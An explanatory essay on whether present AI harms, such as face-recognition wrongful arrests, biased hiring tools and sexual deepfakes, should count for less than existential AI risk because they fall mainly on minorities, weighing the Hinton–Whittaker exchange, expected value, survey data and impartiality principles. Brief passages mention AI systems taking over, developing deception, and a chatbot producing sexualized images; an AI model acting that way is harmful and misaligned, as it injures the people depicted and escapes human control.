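# Whether present AI harms should count for less because they fall mainly on minority groups

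## The claim and the reasons that could support it

Present AI harms are those that AI systems in use already cause, or will cause within a few years. Police have arrested innocent people after facial-recognition software misidentified them, hiring tools have favored men, and people use image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent. Many of these harms are concentrated, meaning that their victims come mostly from one identifiable group. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers believe that future AI poses one. Some people hold that present AI harms matter less than this risk, because the harms fall on particular groups while the catastrophe threatens everyone. They could hold this view for several reasons, including prejudice and some that have nothing to do with the victims.

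### The exchange of May 2023

The best-known dispute on this point began with a television interview. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, had just resigned from Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. In the 2 May transcript from CNN (2023), the interviewer Jake Tapper brings up earlier whistleblowers and names Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI group. She and her colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Among other things, it described how these models pick up stereotypes about race, gender and disability from their training data. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a quarrel over the paper. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she says the company fired her, and the company says she resigned.

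Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton answered that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI systems "getting more intelligent than us and taking over". He did not say who present AI harms fall on, and Tapper had not asked.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, replied later that week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had herself left Google in 2019, after organizing employees against a military contract. The interviewer quoted Hinton's phrase to her and described Gebru's paper as one about harm to marginalized people. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, when they are "felt most acutely by people who have been historically minoritized".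 She named Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took this denial to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She then spoke as an imagined Hinton, who has millions of dollars and stakes in many AI startups, is unaffected by these harms, and would see his position threatened only if "a sci-fi fantasy" came to life.

The words "to me" are therefore Whittaker's interpretation, and she and her interviewer were the ones who brought up the identity of the victims. Hinton's remark compares two dangers by how serious they are, and the feature he picked out was loss of control to a superior intelligence. Whittaker may still be right about what lay behind the remark.

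Part of the disagreement is also about the word "existential". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that people worried about AI takeover use it for the extinction of humanity, while critics of present AI systems use it more broadly, for whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Hinton's statement is close to a truism in the narrow sense, since a biased hiring tool does not threaten the species, but it is false in the broad sense for anyone whose livelihood or liberty depends on such a tool. The two sides could accept each other's statements once the word was defined and still disagree about which danger should come first.

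A few months later, Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by the remark. He kept the ranking, saying that the replacement of humans as "the apex intelligence" was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". But he added that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

### Four premises

The claim that present AI harms matter less needs a premise to support it, and at least four are available.

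- Identity: a harm to a member of a minority group counts for less, person for person, than the same harm to somebody else.
- Number: present AI harms affect fewer people than an AI catastrophe would.
- Universality: a harm that reaches everyone weighs more than the sum of the harms to each person.
- Nature of the risk: an AI catastrophe differs from present AI harms in severity, probability or permanence, and none of these depends on who suffers.

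No one appears to have openly defended the identity premise, which turns up instead as an accusation. Bristow and colleagues, who collected the complaints that each side makes about the other, record the charge that people focused on extinction are elitist and care too little about harms concentrated in minority groups. They name nobody who admits to it. They also withheld some references because the topic is sensitive, including the source for a complaint that somebody had dismissed concerns about present harms as "pet issues", so we can't tell from their list whether anyone has put the identity premise in writing. Whittaker said in an interview with Slate, excerpted in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that her opponents treat threats to minoritized people as unimportant "implicitly" and "maybe not out loud". The lack of open support is weak evidence about private attitudes,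 because anyone who held this view would have good reason to keep quiet.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has made risks from advanced AI a priority, is one adherent of the number premise. It wrote that "all else equal" it was more interested in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the sentence as an example of a reason for working on advanced AI. The sentence combines a premise about the number of people affected with one about how severely they are affected, and a reader can accept either premise without the other.

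Hinton came close to the universality premise in his CNN interview, a few minutes after his remark on Gebru. "We're all in the same boat," he said of an AI takeover, and he compared it with nuclear war, which everybody loses. He was answering a question about international rules. His point was that China and the United States could agree to prevent a disaster that would hurt both, whereas agreement is harder on robot soldiers, from which one country may hope to gain. That is a claim about when rivals cooperate. The universality premise needs something like the claim that a death in a universal disaster counts for more than a death in a local one, which Hinton did not make. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states how far the harm would reach, but not that total reach adds moral weight of its own. Their alarm does not depend on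 that premise, since the death of every living person is terrible enough when one simply adds up the deaths.

Prominent figures most plainly give the nature of the risk as their reason. Hinton's statement to Rolling Stone is about its severity. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to its probability. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares at "above 95 percent". Someone who believed those figures could put the catastrophe first without holding any view about minorities.

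Hinton gives another reason to worry less about bias, one that fits none of the four premises. In InnovationLeader's *Six Areas of Concern from the Godfather of AI*, he calls bias "relatively easy to fix compared with all the other things", because developers can aim for a system that is significantly less biased than whatever it replaces, rather than a perfect one. That may be too optimistic. Even if he is right, how easy a harm is to fix doesn't determine how much it matters. A serious harm that is easy to fix would be a good candidate for immediate attention.

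### Expected value

Discussions of catastrophic risk usually use expected value to combine number, severity and probability. The expected loss from a risk is the sum of the sizes of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a town has 10,000 workers and two faulty AI systems. The first system will certainly put 50 people out of work for a year. The second has a 0.4 percent chance of putting all 10,000 out of work for a year, and otherwise does no damage. The expected loss is 50 years of work from the first system and 0.004 × 10,000, or 40 years, from the second. By this measure the first system is the bigger problem, even though the second could harm 200 times as many people. So a comparison of the two needs the probability of each harm as well as the number of people it could affect.

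Each of the four premises can reverse this result, and the table shows one way for each. The figures are expected losses in years of work.

| Premise | Change to the example | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 50 | 40 |
| Identity | The 50 belong to a minority group, and each counts as half a person | 25 | 40 |
| Number | The first system costs only 30 people their jobs | 30 | 40 |
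| Universality | The loss of every job in town counts double the sum of the single losses | 50 | 80 |
| Nature of the risk: severity or permanence | The second system keeps people out of work for two years | 50 | 80 |
| Nature of the risk: probability | The chance of the second loss is 1 percent | 50 | 100 |

If someone says the second system is worse, we therefore don't know why they think so. Only the identity row depends on who the 50 workers are. The universality row also changes the weights, but it adds weight to the total loss without taking any away from the 50. In the other rows, every worker counts the same, and the facts of the case have changed.

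The expected loss in the example also depends heavily on probability. At Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, the second system would have an expected loss of 9,950 years of work. At one in a million, it would be a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. Bristow and colleagues see the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences between the two sides. One side expects that people will eventually be able to build such systems, and the other thinks the chance is negligible, if not zero, for the foreseeable future. This helps explain how a dispute about forecasts became a dispute about character. Whittaker regards AI takeover as fantasy. If she is right, the nature of the risk cannot justify Hinton's ranking, and she has to look for another explanation of why he holds it. If Hinton is right, the risk is enough to explain his ranking without assuming contempt for anybody, although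 a person can have both a good argument and a bad motive.

An expected value calculation can't by itself settle whether present AI harms should count for less, because its result depends on the weights and probabilities one puts in. Some philosophers also deny that such sums should decide between a large loss to one person and small losses to many.

### Two senses of "minority"

"Minority" can mean a group that is small in number or one that is low in power or status. Whittaker uses "minoritized" in the second sense, since she includes women, who are about half of humanity. In the Slate interview she also lists low-wage workers and people in countries on the verge of climate catastrophe. The people she calls minoritized are therefore most of the world's population, even counting only women and low-wage men.

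The premise about numbers relies only on the first sense of "minority", a numerically small group. If a harm falls on such a group, the group's size limits the number of victims. A harm that falls on a powerless group may have very many victims, and one has to count them, because AI systems do not harm every woman or every low-wage worker and the total will be lower than the size of the group. Anyone who concludes that these harms affect few people because they fall on minorities has switched between the two senses of the word.

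Whatever force the identity premise has comes from the sense of "minority" that refers to power and status, not number. Nobody thinks a left-handed person's broken arm matters less because few people are left-handed. A group's size limits how many people a harm can reach, but not how much each of them suffers. Critics suspect that comfortable people discount the suffering of those with little status. In the version that Bristow and colleagues record, the critics mix the two senses by describing harms concentrated in minority groups "as opposed to affecting the majority of humanity". A defender of extinction research can then answer a charge about status with an argument about numbers, without either side noticing the change of subject.

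### Why the usual labels mislead

Writers on AI often call present harms "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone show that these labels mix four separate things: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. A biased system in use today, for example, can have a long-term effect if it causes an injustice that lasts for generations. Mixing these things also causes confusion in practice. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But as two other researchers replied, Bostrom's argument does not depend on their coming soon. Bristow and colleagues add that the labels can make people who work on discrimination look shortsighted and people who work on loss of control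 look farsighted, even though loss of control may itself do significant harm within a decade.

The picture of two opposed camps is also a simplification. The two groups do come from different academic traditions and have often had little to do with each other, and some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But many people fit neither description. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien 2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, calls both the short-term and long-term dangers "very serious", and he had raised the problem of biased data for years. *Can Humanity Survive AI* notes that Sam Bowman signed a public statement on extinction risk and has also done research to reveal and reduce algorithmic bias. Observers even disagree about how many sides there are. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*,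 on Schneier on Security, describes three, while the linguist Emily Bender, in a post that OODA Loop reprinted, rejects talk of a "schism" as ahistorical. The camp a person is placed in is a poor guide to which of the four premises they accept, since someone can spend a career on extinction risk and still hold that every wrongful arrest counts in full.

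## Who is harmed by AI now, and whom a catastrophe would reach

The claim that present AI harms fall "mainly" on minorities can mean that AI systems harm members of a minority at a higher rate than other people, or that most of the victims belong to a minority. The rate can be higher for a minority even when most of the victims don't belong to it.

Most victims of a faulty AI system can come from the majority even when members of a minority face five times the risk. Suppose a country has one million people, 10 percent of whom belong to a minority, and the system harms one in every 1,000 members of the majority and five in every 1,000 members of the minority. It would then harm 900 people from the majority and 500 from the minority, who would make up about 36 percent of the victims.

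If a group is a fraction *p* of the population and suffers a harm at *r* times the rate of everyone else, its share of the victims is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). The group makes up more than half of the victims only when *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*. For a group that is 10 percent of the population, the rate has to be more than nine times that of everyone else. For a group that is half the population, any higher rate is enough. A high rate is evidence that a system treats a group badly, but whether the harm falls mainly on a minority depends on the group's share of the victims.

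### Wrongful arrests and false accusations

Many US police departments run photographs of suspects through software that searches a database for similar faces. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler's tally for the American Civil Liberties Union, lists 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after a false match. One was Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, who lost her job and spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

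The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number is probably higher, because the public learns of a case only when somebody discovers that police used the software. In Williams's case, police did not tell the court they had used it when they applied for a warrant.

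Most of the 14 known victims on Yu and Wessler's list, meaning at least eight, are Black. Black people make up about 14 percent of the US population, so a Black American has been at least eight times as likely as other Americans to end up on the list. Here the minority has both the higher rate and the larger share of cases. The numbers are small, though, and a few newly discovered cases could change the ratio a good deal.

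It is less clear how much of this pattern comes from the software. Yu and Wessler point to studies in which face recognition produced more false matches for people of color, women, the young and the old. But the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Software that was equally accurate for every group could still produce the same pattern if police used it more often on Black suspects.

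How police use a match also matters. In at least seven cases, they put the person the software had picked into a photo lineup next to people who looked less like the suspect, and a witness chose the lookalike. Angela Lipps of Tennessee was held for more than five months after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a match. According to her lawsuit, police in neighboring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a man in Florida whom the software correctly identified from photographs that a sex offender had copied from his Facebook page to use on a dating app.

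Arrests are the most serious outcome of a false face recognition match and probably one of the rarest, so a count of arrests leaves out other people who are harmed. Between 2012 and 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted innocent customers, disproportionately in non-white neighborhoods, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

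Errors in welfare systems can reach many more people at once. In the Netherlands, thousands of families lost money after the authorities wrongly accused them of childcare-benefit fraud. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a failure of automated risk prediction. The tax office's risk model counted the lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. The harm had thousands of victims even though it fell heavily on a minority.

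### Hiring, sexual deepfakes and fraud

The groups that hiring tools disadvantage vary. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 invented resumes with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but it could add up if many employers used the same model. The experiment did not measure actual hiring decisions.

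In the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday after more than 100 job rejections. Many employers use Workday's software to handle applications, and Mobley alleges that it discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. If the claim succeeds, the people harmed will belong to an age group that includes about half of American workers.

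Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that put a real person into a sexual scene. *2023 State of Deepfakes*, by the security firm Security Hero (2023), counted 95,820 deepfake videos online, classed 98 percent of them as pornographic, and found that 99 percent of the people shown in those were women. Women are half the population, so on these figures their rate is 99 times that of men. Of the harms described here, this one falls most unevenly, but the group it mainly affects is not a numerical minority. The volume has since grown. *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The number of people shown in those images is unknown.

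Fraud is spread much more widely. Criminals use AI to clone voices, write convincing messages and impersonate relatives or employers. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* (2025) put reported losses from internet crime at $16.6 billion. People over 60 lost about $4.9 billion of that, or roughly 30 percent, which is somewhat more than their share of the population. The report does not separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't, so the figures give only a rough idea of whom AI fraud harms.

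On this evidence, the known wrongful arrests fall mainly on a minority in both senses of the word. Sexual deepfakes do so only if "minority" refers to power and status, and fraud doesn't in either sense. Nobody has added up the victims of all present AI harms, so the evidence doesn't show whether most of them belong to minorities.

### How AI Harmonics measures concentration

Vei and colleagues tried to compare many kinds of harm at once, using the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In March and April 2024, experts labeled incidents from the repository by type of harm and group harmed, producing 816 annotations across nine groups. The groups include users, workers, businesses, the general public and "vulnerable groups".

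Users and vulnerable groups appear most often in the annotations. For harms to human rights and civil liberties, vulnerable groups appear in 40 annotations and users in 39. For physical harms, vulnerable groups appear in 22 and users in 14. But "vulnerable groups" covers women, children, disabled people, and ethnic and religious minorities, who together make up most of humanity. The annotations also don't record how many people an incident hurt, so a false arrest of one man and a data leak affecting a million people can each count once.

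The paper then gives each type of harm a score, called AIH, meant to show how concentrated the harm is. The calculation has four steps.

1. For one type of harm, work out what share of the annotations names each of the nine groups.
2. Rank the groups from 1 to 9 by how serious it is when a harm falls on them.
3. Going up the ranking, plot the running total of the shares on the horizontal axis and the rank divided by nine on the vertical axis.
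4. Take the area under the resulting line. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a more urgent type of harm.

The method is adapted from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, but requires only a ranking by severity, not exact amounts. With nine groups, the area equals (*R* − 0.5) / 9, where *R* is the average rank of the groups that the annotations name, so the score is a rescaled average rank.

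The score depends on where the harmed groups rank. In the example ranking that Vei and colleagues use, artists are lowest at 1, vulnerable groups are at 7, government is at 8 and the general public is highest at 9. A harm that fell only on artists would score 0.06, one that fell only on vulnerable groups would score 0.72, and one that fell only on the general public would score 0.94. These scores are far apart even though each harm falls entirely on one group. A harm spread evenly over the nine groups would score 0.5, higher than one that fell only on artists.

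Political and economic harms get the highest score in the paper, 0.85, and human-rights harms get 0.67. The score of 0.85 means that political and economic harms mostly affect groups at the top of the chosen ranking, such as the general public. The paper concludes that political harms are the most sharply concentrated, but the score does not show that they affect a narrow set of people.

Vei and colleagues call their ranking of groups illustrative and invite users to choose their own. In their tests, swapping neighboring groups up to five times hardly changed the order of the harm types, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. But larger changes to the ranking can move the score for political and economic harms anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to decide first whose harms are most serious, which is the question in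 dispute.

### What "everyone" means

An AI catastrophe that killed all humans would kill every member of every minority. Choosing between preventing harms to particular groups and preventing harms to everyone is therefore not a choice between the interests of minorities and those of the majority. A Black man in Detroit can be at higher risk of wrongful arrest than his white neighbor and at the same risk of extinction. He has a reason to want both prevented, whether or not there are further reasons to think extinction especially bad.

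Disasters short of extinction can harm some groups more than others. Covid-19 reached every part of the United States, and anyone could catch it, but it did not shorten lives evenly. *Provisional Life Expectancy Estimates for 2021* (Arias et al., 2022) compares life expectancy at birth before the pandemic with the figure two years later.

| Group in the United States | Fall in life expectancy, 2019 to 2021 (years) |
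|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 6.6 |
| Hispanic | 4.2 |
| Black | 4.0 |
| White | 2.4 |
| Asian | 2.1 |

Covid-19 was the largest cause of these falls, but deaths from accidents and overdoses also rose. The usual explanations for the gap are jobs that people could not do from home, crowded housing, worse health beforehand and poorer medical care. The figures for Asian Americans show that minority status alone does not predict the toll.

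Rate and share differ here too. White Americans made up well over half of those who died in the pandemic, partly because they are older on average and partly because there are more of them. But American Indians lost almost three times as many years of life expectancy as white Americans did. Someone who looked only at the share of deaths would miss this difference and conclude that the pandemic was mainly a white problem.

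If an AI system helped someone release a new virus or shut down a country's hospitals, the same disadvantages would probably make the harm uneven again. Even some existential catastrophes would affect people unequally. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, for example, would still benefit its rulers.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Estimates of "catastrophic" risk from AI often concern events well short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries completed all three.

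The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could allow an AI system to cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or goals that conflict with ours. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

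The study defined catastrophic harm as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in another area of life, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths would be about one in every 8,000 people alive, so a catastrophe by this definition could leave nearly everyone unharmed, and the deaths could all fall within one minority. The study also counted discrimination as catastrophic if it amounted to systemic oppression across the world.

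Dangerous capabilities tied with two other risks as the most severe, averaging 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe at 21.5 percent if nothing changes and 12 percent with precautions. Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks, so its average was at most 3.44, the score of the fifth. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

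The experts on discrimination disagreed widely in their written comments. One gave a 70 percent chance of "substantial" harm and a 30 percent chance of "severe" harm if nothing changes, leaving no probability for catastrophe. Another wrote that governments already use AI to discriminate on purpose, named the Uyghurs in China as an example, and thought the loss of life was high.

The narrow range of average scores means little because the scale has only five steps, which cover very different amounts of harm. "Substantial" physical harm means up to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" covers everything above that. A disaster that killed two million people and the extinction of humanity would both score 5. The averages therefore can't show how much worse the worst outcomes of dangerous capabilities would be than the worst outcomes of discrimination.

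The probabilities have problems too, most of which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. They rated only risks in their own fields, so mostly different people judged discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and each group may have exaggerated the risk it studies. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a much larger disaster, with a threshold such as 800 million deaths. The panel was also a poor sample of the people an uneven disaster would hit hardest, since 68 percent of its members were male and two of the 211 whose region is known came from Africa.

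The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable each is to a risk and how responsible each is for dealing with it. For nearly all the risks, they rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable and at most moderately responsible. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered developers only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Saeri and colleagues conclude that those with the most power to prevent harm have too little incentive to do so.

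These categories are roles, not social groups, so "affected stakeholders" includes both a wealthy customer and a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud, and the ratings do not distinguish between them. One expert asked for a separate category for people on the receiving end of a decision, because a bank that uses a biased tool is in a much better position than the person it refuses a loan. Without one, the study can show that the public is more exposed than the companies that build AI, but not which members of the public are most exposed.

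## Whether a harm can count for less because of who suffers it

The identity premise holds that a harm to a member of a minority group counts for less than the same harm to somebody else. This conflicts with impartiality, the requirement that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Its best-known slogan comes from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, whom John Stuart Mill reported as saying "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism still accept some form of impartiality, but the forms differ in what they rule out.

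### What impartiality requires

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) set out a principle of impartiality that he thought self-evident. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances has to justify it. Sidgwick conceded that this principle is far from a complete guide to conduct, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain about if he were treated that way himself.

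Sidgwick's other principle, which concerns value, is that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, as he put it, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good to come about in one case. That exception matters when saving one person would do more for third parties than saving another.

In *All Animals are Equal*, Peter Singer calls the basic principle of equality "equality of consideration". TheCollector's *What is Peter Singer’s Principle of Equal Consideration?* explains that, for Singer, we must give everyone's similar interests equal weight. This is a moral principle, not a factual claim that people are alike, so no discovery about average differences between groups could refute it. It also doesn't require identical treatment. Singer's example is that feminists who want equality and a right to abortion needn't demand the same right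 for men, who can't have abortions.

One can also be impartial toward some people and not others. The philosopher Bernard Gert, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a person impartial in some respect toward a group if it makes no difference to that person's actions which members benefit or suffer. The Dutch tax office used a risk model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality against applicants for childcare benefit, so it was not impartial among applicants, though it could have been impartial among Dutch citizens.

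### The swap test

Economists state impartiality formally as anonymity. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) defines anonymity for distributions, which are lists of how well each person fares. Under this definition, two distributions are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

The town with two faulty AI systems shows how the identity premise fails this test. One system is certain to put 50 people out of work for a year, and the other has a 0.4 percent chance of doing the same to all 10,000 workers. Suppose all the workers are equally well off beforehand.

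1. At first, the 50 people who lose their jobs belong to a minority. If each counts as half a person, the loss is 25 years of work.
2. Now let those 50 keep their jobs and let 50 workers from the majority lose theirs. As before, 50 people lose a year's work and the other 9,950 lose nothing, so anonymity requires the same verdict.
3. The identity premise gives a different verdict, because the loss is now 50 years.
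4. The order of the two systems changes too. The risky system has an expected loss of 40 years, or slightly less if the discount applies to the minority workers among the 10,000. It is therefore the worse system before the swap and the better one afterward, although nobody has lost any more than before.

*Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous* (2025) proves that permutation invariance is equivalent to anonymity for any complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of outcomes. Permutation invariance looks weaker because it requires only that the order of two outcomes stays the same when we reshuffle people in the same way in both. Anyone who accepts it for a complete ranking must therefore accept anonymity too.

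In an infinite population, anonymity can conflict with the idea that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In one example, there is a person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero. In outcome A, everyone from 0 upward is happy and the rest are not, while in outcome B only those from 1 upward are happy. Giving each person's welfare in A to the next person up produces B, so anonymity makes the outcomes equally good. Yet A is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so it seems better than B. This conflict can't arise with a finite number of people, such as those alive today.

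The swap test shows that the identity premise is incompatible with impartiality, but someone could reject impartiality itself. They would then bear Sidgwick's burden of proof and have to name a difference that justifies the discount. Philosophers find it hard to say what makes all humans equal, since belonging to the same species seems a poor reason. But the usual proposals, such as the capacity to suffer or to reason, do not separate minorities from majorities.

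### Weights that impartiality allows

Anonymity rules anything out only if a place on the list describes how well a life goes, without the name or group of the person living it. A defender of the identity premise could say that minority status is part of a person's place, so that it moves with the swap. But one could protect any prejudice in the same way, and anonymity would then rule out nothing.

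Weighting harms by severity passes the test of swapping the victims. Six months in jail is worse than a false accusation in a drugstore, and it would still be worse if the two victims changed places. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off also passes, because anyone could be in that position.

The principle of anonymity rules out giving a harm more or less weight solely because of the victim's group. Counting a Black man's wrongful arrest double because he is Black violates it just as much as counting it half. Anyone who thinks his arrest matters more needs another reason, such as his poverty or the wrong of discrimination.

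The same event can also do different amounts of harm to different people. After a night in a cell, a salaried employee may lose only some sleep, while an hourly worker may lose her job. Giving the hourly worker's night more weight is impartial, because she loses more.

### Family, compatriots and public bodies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) observes that most of us show considerable partiality toward relatives, friends and other loved ones. If a father could save either his own daughter or a stranger's and tossed a coin to decide, we would think something was wrong with him as a father. Close relationships, which are among the best things in life, could not exist between people who gave each other no priority.

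Lange (2022) distinguishes permissible partiality, which lets people do less than would be impartially best, from required partiality, which obliges them to put those close to them first. Many people extend this obligation to fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists them alongside friends, family, colleagues and people we have made promises to. One argument for including fellow citizens is that they pay for the same institutions and obey the same laws, and so owe each other a share of the benefits.

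Others defend partiality as a division of labor. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, distinguishes general duties, which we owe people merely because they are people, from special duties, which we owe particular individuals. He sees national boundaries as a way to assign each person a protector. Sidgwick similarly thought that most people should mainly look after a limited number of others, even if they aim at everyone's good.

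None of this allows a public body to discount harm to a minority. The father who saves his daughter doesn't have to believe that the other child's death is less bad, and he can accept that the other father would save his own child instead, because everyone may follow the same rule. The identity premise goes further and treats the minority member's loss as smaller from everyone's point of view.

A public body also has the same relationship with its minority citizens as with its other citizens. If shared institutions create special duties, the Dutch state had those duties toward the families it wrongly accused, who lived under its laws like their neighbors. Partiality also mostly concerns whom to help. A mother may feed her own children first, but she may not steal food from the children next door. People who favor compatriots in giving aid usually accept duties not to kill, deceive or harm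 anyone, including foreigners. A police department that jails the wrong person has done harm, so it cannot justify this by saying that it may favor its own.

Charities have more freedom to favor a particular group. An association of deaf people may spend its money on deaf people, because it openly serves them and does not claim that others matter less. But a foundation that says it chooses causes by how much good they do cannot cite special ties to justify giving a minority's suffering less weight.

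A majority's special tie to its own race would lack what makes friendship or citizenship seem to matter, because sharing a skin color with millions of strangers involves no promises, joint projects or common institutions. The distinction between race and citizenship is not perfectly sharp, since citizens are mostly strangers to each other too. Lange notes that partiality may be in tension with the ideal of moral equality, and compatriots are one of the harder cases.

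### Beckstead on lives in rich and poor countries

Even if everyone's welfare counts the same, a harm to one person can still count for more than a harm to another, because saving one may do more for third parties. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which only one of two people could be rescued, Archbishop Fénelon or his chambermaid. He argued for saving the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's mother, because the archbishop would do more good for more people.

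Nick Beckstead (2013) applied similar reasoning to countries in a doctoral dissertation on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many present choices, or one of the most important. He pointed out that ordinary good deeds have "ripple effects". Curing a child's blindness helps the child, but also frees the parents' time and makes the child a more productive worker later, which benefits still more people. If such gains compound as economies grow, the effects on future generations could outweigh the benefit to the child.

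Beckstead thought that saving lives in rich countries might have larger ripple effects, because those countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He had come to find it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

Beckstead used "important" to mean only good or bad for the world in general, and he said he was setting aside justice and special obligations. He did not claim that a rich person's life is worth more in itself. His reasoning fits Sidgwick's exception for cases where more good is likely to come about. It also passes the swap test, because if a rich and a poor country exchanged economies, the priority would shift to the newly rich country.

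The passage still drew heavy criticism. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, argued that the view favors donations to the rich over the extremely poor and reinforces racial subordination. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, also objected to arguments that could justify shifting resources from the worst off to the best off. One critic would have objected less if Beckstead had added that saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country.

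Defenders replied that longtermism does not require anyone to give money to today's rich, and that the words "other things being equal" already set this difference in cost aside. A dollar does more good in the rich country only if

benefit per life in the rich country / benefit per life in the poor country > cost per life in the rich country / cost per life in the poor country,

where the benefits include all ripple effects. If saving a life costs 100 times as much in the rich country, each life saved there would have to do more than 100 times as much good in total. This is a good answer about where to donate. It doesn't help when the costs are equal, for example when a software company can fix the same dangerous fault first in one country or the other.

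A more basic weakness is that nobody knows how large the ripple effects are, or even whether they are good, as Beckstead himself says. Inequality may make societies less stable, so favoring the rich could do lasting damage. Beckstead also thought that slightly better moral values in the next generation could improve the whole future. By the same reasoning, stopping AI systems from mistreating powerless people might have unusually valuable ripple effects, because it would teach people not to tolerate such treatment.

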